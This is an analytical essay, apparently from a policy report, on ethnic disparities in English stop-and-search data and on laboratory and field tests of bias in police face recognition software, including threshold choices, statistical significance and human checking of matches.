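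Disparity ratios are less reliable when the numbers are small. Dorset Police's *Q4 stop and search performance report 2025/26* gives a ratio of 13.04 for a quarter in which officers made only 481 searches. Few Black people live in the force's area, so a handful of searches more or fewer would change the ratio substantially.

Researchers have tried counting the people actually available to be searched. For the Home Office study *Profiling Populations Available for Stops and Searches*, MVA and Miller (2000) filmed people in public places in five areas at times when police were making searches. Officers tended to search White people more, and Asian people less, than their shares of the available population would predict, and the results for Black people varied by area. Waddington, Stenson and Don (2004) repeated the exercise in Reading and Slough for *In Proportion* and found little sign that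 officers picked out ethnic minorities from the people around them. They concluded that the case against the police had relied on resident-based figures far more than those figures justified.

Bowling and Phillips (2007) replied in *Disproportionate and Discriminatory* that availability is not neutral. Unemployment, exclusion from school and homelessness put people on the street during the day, and all three affect some ethnic groups more than others. The police also choose which streets to patrol and when. If a force patrols the parts of town where most Black residents spend their evenings, the available population will be heavily Black and the searches will look proportionate.

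Suppose 10% of a town's residents are Black, but Black people make up 30% of those on the streets where police make searches, and 30% of those searched. The ratio of their search rate to everyone else's is 1 when measured against the street population and 3.9 when measured against residents. Both ratios are correct, but the first reflects whom officers search once they are on those streets, while the second also reflects the decision to send them there. I think Waddington and colleagues were right that a resident-based ratio can't show that individual officers are biased, and Bowling and Phillips were right that a street-based ratio leaves out the force's own decisions.

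A newer approach tries to predict disparity from the characteristics of an area. Researchers at King's College London started with more than 200 variables and kept the eight most strongly associated with disparity. Their model predicted a Black to White ratio of 3.49 for London in 2023. The actual ratio was 3.82, or 9% higher, which Dawson and colleagues calculate as 4,361 extra searches of Black Londoners. For Asian Londoners, the predicted ratio of 0.91 was almost identical to the actual 0.90.

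In King's College London's *King's leads analysis of largest ever stop and search research*, Yijing Li calls this "clear evidence of unexplained disproportionality", which seems fair. The Mayor of London describes the excess as the gap between the actual level and what the model "suggested it should be". That does not follow, because the researchers chose variables for their correlation with existing disparities. If officers all over London searched Black people twice as often as the evidence warranted, a model built this way could include much of the doubling in its prediction, leaving only a small excess. The 4,361 searches are the part that the area variables do not predict, and nobody has shown that the rest were justified.

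Some of the eight variables are also odd. Disparity was higher in areas with more managers, retired residents and people with health conditions. A prosperous district with few Black residents and a busy high street could produce a very high ratio, for the same reason as Kensington. The model also identified 24 wards, the small areas that elect councillors, where the ratio could reach 48. The Metropolitan Police should examine those wards closely, starting with who was on the street.

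### Individual officers and their patrols

*Officer bias, over-patrolling and ethnic disparities in stop and search* (Vomfell and Stewart, 2021) covers about 36,000 searches by about 1,100 officers in one large English force. To split the disparity into parts, it compares each officer's searches with two baselines: the ethnic mix of the crime suspects the officer dealt with and that of the areas the officer patrolled.

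The second baseline separates the effect of officers' choices from the effect of where they patrol. In a simplified example, a group makes up 10% of the people in a force's area, 20% of the people in the neighbourhoods where one constable patrols, and 40% of the people she searches. The group's share of her searches is four times its share of the population. Where she patrols doubles the group's share from 10% to 20%, and her choices on patrol double it again to 40%.

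Most officers in the study searched ethnic minorities more than either baseline would predict. The force also patrolled areas with large minority populations more heavily, which accounted for most of the over-representation of Asian people. Both causes mattered for Black people, but officers' own choices contributed more. Neither side of the benchmark dispute therefore fully explains the results. Waddington and colleagues' view fits this force's figures for Asian people reasonably well, but fits those for Black people much less well.

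The suspects baseline depends on which offences come to police attention. If policing has already inflated the number of minority suspects, the comparison would understate officers' bias. "Officer bias" also covers any gap left unexplained, and some of that gap could arise because officers sometimes act on descriptions or intelligence missing from the data. The 36,000 searches average only about 33 for each of the 1,100 officers, so the general pattern is much more certain than the estimate for any one officer.

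The design is still close to what the Royal Commission wanted supervisors to do. It needed each officer's identity, the ethnicity of each person searched and some record of where the officer had been, so published force totals would not have been enough.

### Find rates and the outcome test

Another approach, the outcome test, compares find rates between groups instead of using the population benchmark. It draws on the economist Gary Becker's argument that discrimination should show up in results. If officers search one group on weaker evidence than another, their searches of that group should find something less often. A major advantage of the test is that it needs no information about people the police did not search.

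*The Colour of Injustice* (Shiner et al., 2018) used this reasoning to infer that officers had weaker grounds for searching Black people. Police searched Black people for drugs at almost nine times the rate for White people, but a smaller share of those searches found drugs. This test has a flaw known as infra-marginality. Officers apply a double standard if they require less suspicion to search members of one group, but a find rate is an average over everyone searched and doesn't measure that minimum level of suspicion.

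Suppose officers search anyone with at least a 25% chance of carrying something illegal, whatever group the person belongs to. In both groups, half the people they search have a 30% chance. The other half have a 90% chance in group A and a 50% chance in group B. The find rates are therefore 60% for group A and 40% for group B. On the outcome test, the officers look biased against group B, even though they applied the same standard to both groups. The rates differ because group A included more people who were very likely to be carrying something illegal.

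The test can also miss real discrimination. In the example, group B has a find rate of 40%. Suppose officers will search members of another group, C, on a 10% chance of finding something. If half the people searched in group C have a 10% chance and half have a 70% chance, group C's find rate is also 40%, even though the officers are applying a double standard.

In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017) proposed a correction to the outcome test. Their threshold test uses search rates and find rates together to estimate how much suspicion officers require before searching members of each group. Applied to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, it indicated that police searched Black and Hispanic drivers on less evidence than White drivers. The test has to assume something about how suspicion is distributed within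 each group, which nobody observes, but this is a weaker assumption than the outcome test needs.

A more basic problem with English data is that the usual measure of success is arrest. In the year to March 2025, 16.7% of searches of Black people led to arrest, compared with 14.5% for White people and 13.6% for Asian people, according to the Home Office. In London the Black and White rates were almost the same, at 17.7% and 18%. Under an outcome test, the national figures would mean that officers require slightly more evidence to search a Black person than a White person.

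I would not put much weight on arrest rates as evidence of how good the grounds for searches were. When an officer finds a small amount of cannabis, she may arrest the person or use a community resolution, an informal agreement that avoids prosecution. If officers choose arrest more readily for Black people, the arrest rate for Black people rises even if the grounds for searching them are no better. Some arrests may also be unrelated to what the officer was searching for. The Home Office now asks forces for the reason for each arrest, but some forces enter the reason for the search by default and others always enter "other".

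Find rates also depend heavily on what officers are looking for. The Mayor of London reports that 19,054 searches for weapons in a year found 1,860 weapons, a rate of just under 10%. London's overall find rate is far higher because most searches are for drugs. A force could therefore raise its overall find rate by searching more people for drugs and fewer for weapons.

The Metropolitan Police announced a record find rate of 36% for July 2026. StopWatch objected in *A critique of new 'highs' in Met stop-search figures* (2026) that the force had not released the full data behind this figure. The rate of positive outcomes in London was 33.9% in the year to February 2025, so the improvement is modest if the two figures measure the same thing.

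The grounds officers record for a search are more direct evidence of the standard they apply. Dawson and colleagues had a panel of community representatives code the grounds in 600 search records for features such as a smell of cannabis, nervous behaviour or a matching description. They used these to train 18 language models, which coded all 152,000 Metropolitan Police searches from 2023 that had recorded grounds. Records for Black Londoners were vaguer and more subjective than those for White Londoners, which more often contained firm evidence, such as an admission or an officer's account of seeing a theft. Records for both groups were equally long and had similar numbers of spelling mistakes, so hasty typing is unlikely to explain the difference.

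One record in the study describes a man who walked past an officer in the Strand, gave him "a furtive glance" and looked away. He denied having drugs or weapons, then patted his pocket. The officer could see no bulge in it, but reasoned that drugs are easy to conceal. By that reasoning, a pocket would probably be suspicious with or without a bulge.

The quality of the grounds for searching Black Londoners fell at times of day when officers were making more searches, but the quality of the grounds for searching White Londoners did not. This suggests that whatever officers rely on when they are hurried disadvantages Black Londoners, though the study does not identify what that is. The hand-coded sample came from only three boroughs, and officers write the grounds themselves, so a weak record may reflect a weak search or just poor writing. Dawson and colleagues estimate that better grounds would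 reduce the disparity by only 11% to 19%.

### Searches without suspicion

If the need for reasonable suspicion restrains officers, disparities should be wider where they can search without it, as in areas authorised under section 60. The government loosened the conditions for authorising an area from 2019. An inspector can now authorise one, and the authorising officer no longer has to believe that serious violence will occur, only that it may.

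The older figures fit the prediction. The Criminal Justice Alliance, a network of charities, calculated in *More Harm Than Good* (2021) that police searched Black people under section 60 at 18 times the rate for White people in the year to March 2020. The ratio for all searches that year was about 9.

The missing suspicion test may not explain the whole difference. Section 60 applies only in places that police have chosen, and if those places have large Black populations, the national ratio will be high even if officers there search people at random. Section 60 searches are also for weapons, and weapons searches in London have a wider disparity even when officers need suspicion. A fair comparison would use section 60 searches and suspicion-based weapons searches on the same streets, with the people present as the benchmark for both.

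Police also use section 60 rarely, and its use varies widely between forces and years. They made 5,572 searches under it in the year to March 2025, compared with 522,670 under section 1 of PACE and related laws, and fewer than half of all forces used it. After the killings in Southport in July 2024 and the disorder that followed, Merseyside's annual total rose from 652 to 1,810, almost a third of all section 60 searches in England and Wales. Merseyside's population is mostly White, so the national ratio for that year will partly reflect where the disorder happened.

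The difference in results is clearer. Officers made an arrest after 3.6% of section 60 searches and 15.0% of section 1 searches. Supporters of section 60 can answer that it exists to deter people from carrying knives, and that a successful deterrent would leave little to find. Arrest rates cannot settle that argument, but they do show that almost everyone searched under section 60 is not arrested. If Black people are over-represented in these searches, they are also over-represented among those searched without being arrested.

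StopWatch's *Normalising suspicionless stop and search* (2025) argues that the overall fall in searches hides a growing willingness among some large forces to search without suspicion. Section 60 searches rose by 5.4% while section 1 searches fell. But police used to search without suspicion far more often under section 44 of the Terrorism Act 2000. They stopped doing so in July 2010, after the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the practice, and in the past seven years they have not used the narrower power that replaced section 44.

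### Encounters and people missing from the records

Many encounters never produce a search record. Since 2011, officers have had no national duty to record stopping a teenager, asking where he is going and letting him walk on. Police can also stop any driver without giving a reason under the Road Traffic Act 1988, and for years forces had no general duty to record drivers' ethnicity. The Mayor of London says a London pilot that examined disparities in traffic stops led to changes elsewhere in the country. If officers often question one group before deciding whom to search, the search figures will leave out that questioning.

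Surveys fill part of this gap. In a face-to-face survey of 19,200 Londoners a year, 8% said police had stopped and searched them in London at some time. Dawson and colleagues counted a stop as procedurally just if the person said the officers were polite, treated them with respect and explained the reason. Overall, 56% of stops met all three conditions, compared with only 37% of stops of Black Londoners. Search forms would not show this difference in how people felt they were treated, because officers fill them in.

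Search records have become more likely to lack the person's ethnicity since PACE first required officers to record it. The share of searches without a self-defined ethnicity rose from 4% in the year to March 2011 to 21% in the year to March 2023, before falling to 18%. People can refuse to answer, and officers sometimes fail to ask. The officer's own observation is an imperfect substitute because it has no "Mixed" category, so officers have to put people of mixed background in another group. This probably explains part of the gap between the ratios of 3.8 and 4.9. Ethnicity can be missing even more often for rarely used powers. StopWatch reports that the Metropolitan Police searched 98 people under section 43 of the Terrorism Act in the year to March 2026 and recorded the ethnicity of only 54.

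The figures also count searches, not people. The finding that Black people are 3.8 times more likely to be searched could reflect police searching many people once or a smaller number every few weeks. The Home Office has asked forces to attach an identifier to each person, but many records have none, and some forces have given the same identifier to people who are obviously different. This may be the most damaging omission for anyone trying to understand resentment of the police in a particular neighbourhood.

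Forces also still differ in how they check their records, more than forty years after the Royal Commission reported. Of the 43 forces that answered the Home Office's questions about data quality, 18 explicitly said that a sergeant or other supervisor reviews every search. Others take samples or show selected records and body-worn video to panels of local people.

The largest gap in stop-and-search records is that they omit the people officers saw but left alone. If a constable watches two nervous teenagers and searches only one, the other will not appear in the data. Researchers cannot check whether the two behaved alike, or whether the second had a knife. Find rates therefore don't measure how many weapons police miss, and researchers studying bias have to take a benchmark from the census, a street camera or a list of suspects. To test directly whether ethnicity changed the decision, they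 would have to show officers the same behaviour from people of different ethnic groups, under controlled conditions that don't exist on an ordinary patrol.

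## Controlled tests of police face recognition and its human checkers

To test face recognition software, researchers photograph volunteers whose identities they know, then search for each one in a large database of strangers. In some searches the database also contains another photograph of the volunteer, and the share of these searches that find it is the true positive identification rate. In the rest the researchers leave that photograph out, so any match is wrong, and the share that return a match is the false positive identification rate. The software scores every candidate, so researchers can calculate both rates at any match threshold. They can also calculate them separately for any group of volunteers.

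The National Physical Laboratory has used the same set of faces to test four police systems. In the summer of 2022 it recruited about 400 people aged 12 to 76, including 60 Black women and 51 Black men. Most came from agencies that supply film extras, and the under-18s were police cadets. The database of other people they could be mistaken for came from Metropolitan Police custody records. It held about 180,000 photographs of 116,000 people, split equally between Asian, Black and White women and men. Software mostly confuses people with others of the same ethnicity and sex, so a database full of White men would give a White man more chances of being misidentified.

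### NEC NeoFace and live cameras

Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested NeoFace, the software that the Metropolitan and South Wales forces used for all three kinds of face recognition. For the live test, volunteers walked repeatedly past police cameras in London and Cardiff, mixed in with the shoppers. The laboratory then replayed the footage against the custody photographs. About 4,000 walks produced these false matches:

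| Threshold | People falsely matched | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 15 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 33 | 8 | 22 | 3 |

Black volunteers made 29% of the walks but were two-thirds of the people falsely matched at a setting of 0.56, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Mansfield found no statistically significant imbalance at 0.6 and above, so he judged the system equitable at those settings and recommended that police use 0.6 or higher. At 0.6, with a watchlist of 10,000, he expected a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000. The software recognised people on the list 89% of the time.

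The police web page *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* reports the results and adds that retrospective and phone searches showed no demographic variation. Mansfield ran those searches without a threshold, and the software ranked the right person first every time. But without a threshold, it also returns a list of strangers whenever the person is not on file, so the false positive rate is 100% for everyone and can't show demographic differences. In the retrospective searches, he found that 17 people had scored 0.56 or higher for similarity to a stranger, and 11 of them were Black.

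Mansfield told MPs that the live system shows bias against Black people at low thresholds, but that he believed police did not use them, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*. Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy pointed out in *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023) that the Metropolitan Police had used a low threshold, 0.55, in ten trials between 2016 and 2019. The force has since changed to a newer version of NeoFace, so the 2022 results do not give the error rates for those trials. The centre's complaint that this testing came after many deployments still holds.

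### Cognitec and the Police National Database

Searches of the Police National Database use different software, from the company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory ran 3,513 searches with the right person on file and 3,914 without. These are the false positive identification rates:

| Group | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% |
| Black | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
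| White | 0.0% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.8, a search for a Black woman who was not on file returned a false match about one time in ten, compared with one in 250 for a Black man. The combined rate for Black people, 5.5%, is just over half the women's rate and more than ten times the men's. Separate tables for ethnicity and sex would have hidden the high rate for Black women, which is good evidence for reporting combinations of characteristics. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

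At a threshold of 0.8, false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for White women. At 0.7 the ratio falls below 5, but the gap between the two rates grows from about 10 percentage points to 57. A force could therefore make its disparity ratio look much better by choosing a threshold at which the software wrongly matches far more Black women. Any reporting rule would need to require the rates as well as the ratio.

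Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false positive in the test but created a disparity in missed matches. The software then failed to find 13% of the Black people who were on file, compared with 9% of White people and 2% of Asian people. A missed match may benefit the suspect but not the victim of the crime.

The laboratory also estimated whose photographs would wrongly appear as the top candidate if police searched for people in the same proportions as they arrest them. At 0.7, Black women would be 9% of these wrong candidates, although they made up about 1% of arrests in the data. White men would be 29% of the wrong candidates, compared with 69% of arrests.

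### The threshold reversal of 2024

The Home Office commissioned this testing in winter 2023, according to its *Summary* (2025). Liberty Investigates found that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces, then ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

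According to the council's documents, the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias, but at a serious loss of operational effectiveness. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". Their worry is reasonable, because a search that returns nobody cannot help to catch a rapist, and a wrong candidate may do little harm if a trained operator rejects it. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, replied that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and doubted that it would survive in court. He added that wrong matches waste police time.

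How much police lost depends on how many of the missing results were correct. In the laboratory, raising the threshold all the way from 0.7 to 0.9 lost only about 8% of the true matches. In police use, three-quarters of the searches that had returned results no longer did after the threshold rose. Either most of the lost results were wrong, or the images that police submit score much lower than the laboratory's photographs. The first explanation would strengthen Fussey's case, while the second would strengthen the forces' case and make the laboratory's figures a poor guide to police work. The council could have checked by counting how often operators confirmed a match at each threshold, but the reported documents include no such count.

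The Home Office and the council refused to say which threshold police now use. However, the Home Office disclosed that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the operational threshold, if that person is on file. In the laboratory's results, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the false positive rate for Black women was at least 9.9%.

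The Home Office published the test on 4 December 2025, the day it opened a consultation on the legal framework for face recognition and promised to expand its use. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* called the release a "poorly-communicated information dump". In its summary, the department said the software was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

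The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had heard about the bias only a week earlier. Its deputy commissioner said in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was "disappointing" that nobody had told the office before, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The APCC (2025), the association of elected commissioners who oversee forces, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design". It also objected that people had known of the failures for some time without telling the communities affected.

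Police chiefs knew about the bias for more than a year before the public did. Parliament had no national figures on the ethnicity of people searched when it passed PACE, but in this case officials had good figures and did not publish them. The government now proposes a duty to test software, which would not have made this result public because the test had already taken place.

### The Idemia replacement and the NIST results

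The Home Office has bought a replacement from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and found that the lowest score for a true match was 3981 on Idemia's scale, while the highest for a stranger was 3051. Any threshold from 3052 to 3981 therefore gave no errors of either kind.

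Idemia also did better than Cognitec when the laboratory lowered the threshold far enough to cause errors. At a setting where 2% of all searches for people not on file returned a false match, Idemia's rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for White women. At a similar overall rate, Cognitec's figures were 9.9% and 0.1%. Bias as large as Cognitec's is therefore a fault of one product, and buying a better one can remove most of it. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the police version dates from 2020 and that Cognitec has since released several updates, with better results in American tests.

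Those American tests come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which evaluates software that developers submit. Its tests are far larger than any in Britain. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms on more than 18 million photographs. When the software compared one photograph with another, false positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100. Some algorithms that searched whole databases, as police do, showed no detectable difference between groups.

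NIST's latest results suggest that better accuracy has not eliminated bias. Singal (2026), in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*, reports that the best database-search products are now similarly accurate. Security World Market's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* repeats Idemia's statement that it came first in most scenarios, including a search of 12 million people's police photographs. But Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that gaps between groups persisted in September's one-to-one comparisons, even as the leading developers changed. These gaps are a reason to test police products for bias, but the one-to-one results cannot replace that test because they do not transfer directly to database searches.

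### Sample size and "no significant bias"

By convention, a difference between groups is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. At a threshold of 0.6, NeoFace recognised Black women on 83% of their walks and the other groups on 90%, a gap that chance would produce 5.1% of the time. Mansfield therefore classed it as not significant, though a few more misses among Black women could have changed that result.

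False matches are even harder to judge because there are so few. Fussey complained that the Metropolitan Police's public claims rested on "just seven false matches", according to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*. None of the seven people falsely matched at a threshold of 0.6 was White, though 42% of the volunteers were. If ethnicity made no difference, that would happen about 2% of the time. Odd patterns are easy to find after looking at the results, so this does not prove bias at 0.6, but it is consistent with the imbalance at lower thresholds, where there are more errors.

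A test with no errors is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent searches all avoid an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is still 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Idemia's 3,914 searches without a false match are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 0.08%, or about 1 in 1,300. Black women were 15% of the volunteers, so roughly 590 of the searches were for them, and the upper limit for them is about 0.5%, or 1 in 200. Both limits assume that the threshold was fixed before the test. But the laboratory found Idemia's error-free range from the scores in this same test, and a setting chosen that way tends to do worse on new faces.

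The searches were also not independent, since the laboratory searched for each person about ten times and some faces produce more false matches than others. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), for example, the software raised seven false alerts at a threshold of 55, all for three people. The rates for each group imply that one Black woman set off five of the seven. If some faces are prone to false matches, the relevant sample is the 60 Black women rather than their hundreds of searches. Even if one Black woman in twenty had such a face, the test would have about a 5% chance of including none of them.

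The laboratory judged Corsight equitable at a setting of 55 because seven alerts were too few to show a significant difference. At 50 there were 21 alerts from ten people, and the difference became significant. With a watchlist of 18,000, the laboratory expected a false alert for 0.27% of Black women at 50, above the College of Policing's limit of 0.1%, so it judged the system not equitable at that setting. The same method gives 0.083% at 55, just inside the limit, but the standard error is as large as the estimate, so the evidence for the favourable verdict is very thin.

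A laboratory would need error-free searches for 3,000 different Black women to show with the same confidence that the rate for Black women is below 1 in 1,000. That trial would be expensive, although police cameras scan that many people in a few busy days. A reporting law should at least require, for each group, the number of errors, the number of people tested and a range for the true rate. Readers could then judge whether "no significant bias" reflects a small difference between groups or too few people tested.

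### People who check the matches

The Home Office says the police are confident that their training and practices "protect the public from the identified bias". A trained operator examines every result from the national database, and an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms. The National Physical Laboratory left these checks out of all four tests, so evidence of how well they work has to come from experiments on other people who compare faces.

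Comparing strangers' faces is hard, even for people who do it for a living. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) describes a test in which Australian passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. They did no better than students, and officers with more experience were no more accurate than those with less.

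Checking the results of a database search is harder, because the software has already picked out the strangers who look most like the person. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, using candidate lists from a passport database. People made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces, and passport officers who used the system daily again did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners, who have much more training, beat both groups by 20 percentage points.

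Those specialists provide the best evidence for the Home Office's position. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), Phillips, Yates and colleagues found that forensic examiners were far more accurate than students on difficult pairs of photographs. Combining an examiner's judgement with a good algorithm's worked better than combining two examiners' judgements. But the examiners had months to finish the task and could use their usual tools. We don't know whether police operators perform like forensic examiners or like passport officers, but the Home Office could find out with a few hundred test searches.

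Checkers are also less accurate with faces from other ethnic groups. In *The other-race effect does not rely on memory*, Megreya, White and Burton (2011) showed British and Egyptian viewers a face and a set of possible matches. Both groups made more mistakes with faces from the other population, even with all the photographs in view. Most police officers in England and Wales are White, so this effect would tend to weaken the check on the searches where Cognitec's software made the most errors.

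The software's suggestion can also influence the person checking it. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed people pairs of faces labelled as the same person or different people. Most labels were right, and accuracy fell when they were wrong. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) found that such labels didn't change how well people could tell faces apart, but did change how much similarity they required before calling a pair a match. The effect was the same whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a person. An investigating officer who knows that an operator has already confirmed a match is therefore not a fully independent second check.

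Even a good human check would leave most of the disparity in place. Suppose police search for 10,000 Black women and 10,000 White women who are not on file, and the software performs as Cognitec's did at 0.8. It would return a stranger for 990 of the Black women and about 10 of the White women. If operators wrongly accepted 14% of these strangers, about 139 false matches would remain for Black women and one or two for White women. Human review would prevent about 860 false matches, but the ratio would still be about 100 to 1. To equalise the false match rates, operators would have to be about 100 times less likely to accept a wrong match for a Black woman than for a White woman.

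The Home Office is right that human review protects many people from the software's errors. But the experiments give no reason to think that review removes the bias, and research on how people recognise faces from other ethnic groups suggests that it could make the bias worse. Review also misses some errors. Wilding and Booth report that police arrested a man over a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited, after retrospective software mistook him for another person of South Asian heritage.

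Operators might make fewer mistakes if they knew more about the software. Biometric Update reports that Marion Oswald of the Alan Turing Institute told MPs it is very hard to decide what to do with a match without understanding the system's settings and risks of error. An operator who knows that the software often misidentifies Black women has a reason to check those matches more carefully. The Home Office says police have reissued their training and guidance since the test, but it has not published any data on whether operators now make fewer mistakes.

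### From the laboratory to the street

The laboratory measured the software's error rates under favourable conditions. Its photographs were mostly sharp, well-posed and large, with the eyes about 200 pixels apart, and it photographed the volunteers around the same time as it filmed them. In police work, CCTV images are often much poorer, and the custody photograph may be years old. The laboratory warns that poorer images can change the scores, so police may need a different threshold.

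A field test in Essex suggests how much recognition rates can differ between evaluations. University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past the force's live cameras in Chelmsford, which used Corsight software. At a threshold of 55, the system recognised 50.7% of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The National Physical Laboratory's figure at that threshold was 89%. The Cambridge test led Essex to suspend its cameras. It also found that the system correctly identified Black people at a higher rate than people from other groups, whereas the laboratory had found no significant difference of that kind.

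False matches were rare in Chelmsford, but four of the six people misidentified were Black, compared with about a quarter of the actors. Wilding and Booth note that the Cambridge report called this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) nevertheless states that neither study found evidence that the software disproportionately misidentifies people. Six errors are too few to establish whether it does, but the force's statement is hard to reconcile with the Cambridge report.

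Essex decided to keep the threshold at 55. The Police Chief Scientific Adviser, Paul Taylor, had advised against raising it because the system would miss more dangerous offenders. In the laboratory, going from 55 to 63 removed the remaining false alerts but lowered the recognition rate from 89% to 83%. People would disagree about whether that trade-off is acceptable, because it depends on who they think should bear the errors, which testing cannot settle.

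The database also affects the size and direction of a disparity. The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs, more than 100 times as many as the test database, so it contains more strangers whom the software could mistake for the person in the probe image. The database's ethnic make-up matters too. Mansfield estimated NeoFace's errors for two imaginary watchlists, based on arrests in London and South Wales. With the London list, at a threshold of 0.56, the false alert rate was 1 in 920 for Black women and 1 in 5,800 for White men. With the smaller and mostly White South Wales list, White men had the highest rate, about 1 in 32,000, while the rate for Black women was below 1 in 100,000. These estimates rest on few errors, but they show that the same software can disadvantage different groups in different places.

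A force therefore needs to know the demographic makeup of its watchlist before it can apply the laboratory's results to its own deployments. Essex Police says it does not routinely collect demographic data on its watchlists, because it chooses people using crime data and intelligence. That may be a fair way to choose them, but without demographic data the force cannot make Mansfield's calculation.

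Test results also go out of date. According to Biometric Update, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, told MPs that the NeoFace study was "a snapshot of a single version of a single system". Essex Police says Corsight has improved its software since the Cambridge study, so the published error rates may no longer apply to the version the force uses.

Laboratory tests with volunteers cannot show which streets police choose for their cameras, how an officer treats someone after a false alert, or how long an innocent person spends proving who they are. Yeung and Li's *From 'wild west' to 'responsible' AI testing 'in-the-wild'* examines European police trials of live face recognition because testing in real settings can collect evidence about how the technology performs there. But most people who pass a police camera never agreed to take part in an experiment,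 so a force that treats its deployments as tests needs rules to protect them.

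## How a model's errors differ from an officer's suspicion

### Truth and testing

A face match is either right or wrong, but a constable can be right to search someone and still find nothing. Because researchers can't count an officer's mistakes from search records, they argue over how often searches find something and who was on the street to be stopped.

This difference strengthens the case for a reporting duty. Parliament could ask officers only for their grounds and results, but it can ask for the error rates of face recognition software. Those rates are harder to measure outside the laboratory. When a search of custody photographs returns the wrong person and an operator rejects the match, nobody knows whether the right person was absent from the database or the software failed to find them. Calculating a false positive identification rate requires a count of searches for people who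 are not in the database, which only a test with known faces can provide. A force can report from its daily work how many of its matches turned out to be wrong, but it can't calculate the false positive identification rate from that number.

Researchers can also rerun software on the same photographs at five thresholds, try a rival product on them, or compare results for Black and White volunteers photographed with the same camera. They cannot repeat an officer's encounter with a teenager and change only the teenager's ethnicity.

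That weakens one reason for copying PACE, since laboratory tests can reveal much about software that only street records could reveal about constables. But a test is possible only if somebody has kept the model. Wilding and Burgess's *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* describes two models that Avon and Somerset Police built to score children's risk of exploitation. When the non-profit Social Finance reviewed them in 2023, it could not find the source code or the list of variables, so it could not test them. The police and Bristol City Council apparently kept no record of why they stopped using the models either. A constable can at least answer questions about a search, but nobody can repeat a software decision without the version, settings and inputs, so a recording duty has to cover all three.

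### Shared settings and repeated errors

An officer's habits affect the people that officer meets, but a threshold affects every search that goes through the system, so changing it can cause more errors than any single constable could. If 100,000 of the retrospective searches that POST counted in 2024 had been for people missing from a shared database, and the software had performed as Cognitec's did in the laboratory, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.75 would have raised the number that returned the wrong person from about 2,700 to 13,100.

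A correction can spread as fast as an error. One upgrade of the outdated Cognitec version that Biometric Update described could have changed the results for every force. Both facts strengthen the case for disclosure, since a single hidden setting can do more harm than any officer, but they weaken the case for copying PACE's method, which relied on sergeants reading thousands of notebooks. Most of what the public needs to know about a threshold fits on one page, but somebody must republish it whenever the setting changes.

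Software also repeats its mistakes. An officer who stops a man on Monday and learns that he is not the suspect will probably recognise him on Tuesday, and a colleague might not have seen the resemblance at all. The software gives the same pair of photographs the same score every time. New photographs of the same person will score differently, but the National Physical Laboratory's figures suggest that errors still cluster around particular people. At a threshold of 0.8, roughly 590 searches for Black women gave a false positive rate of 9.9%. If those searches had been independent, the standard error, which measures the typical effect of chance, would have been √(0.099 × 0.901 / 590), or 1.2 percentage points. The laboratory's published standard error is 2.6 points. We would expect a gap of that size if the software repeatedly matched some women to strangers and rarely did so for others.

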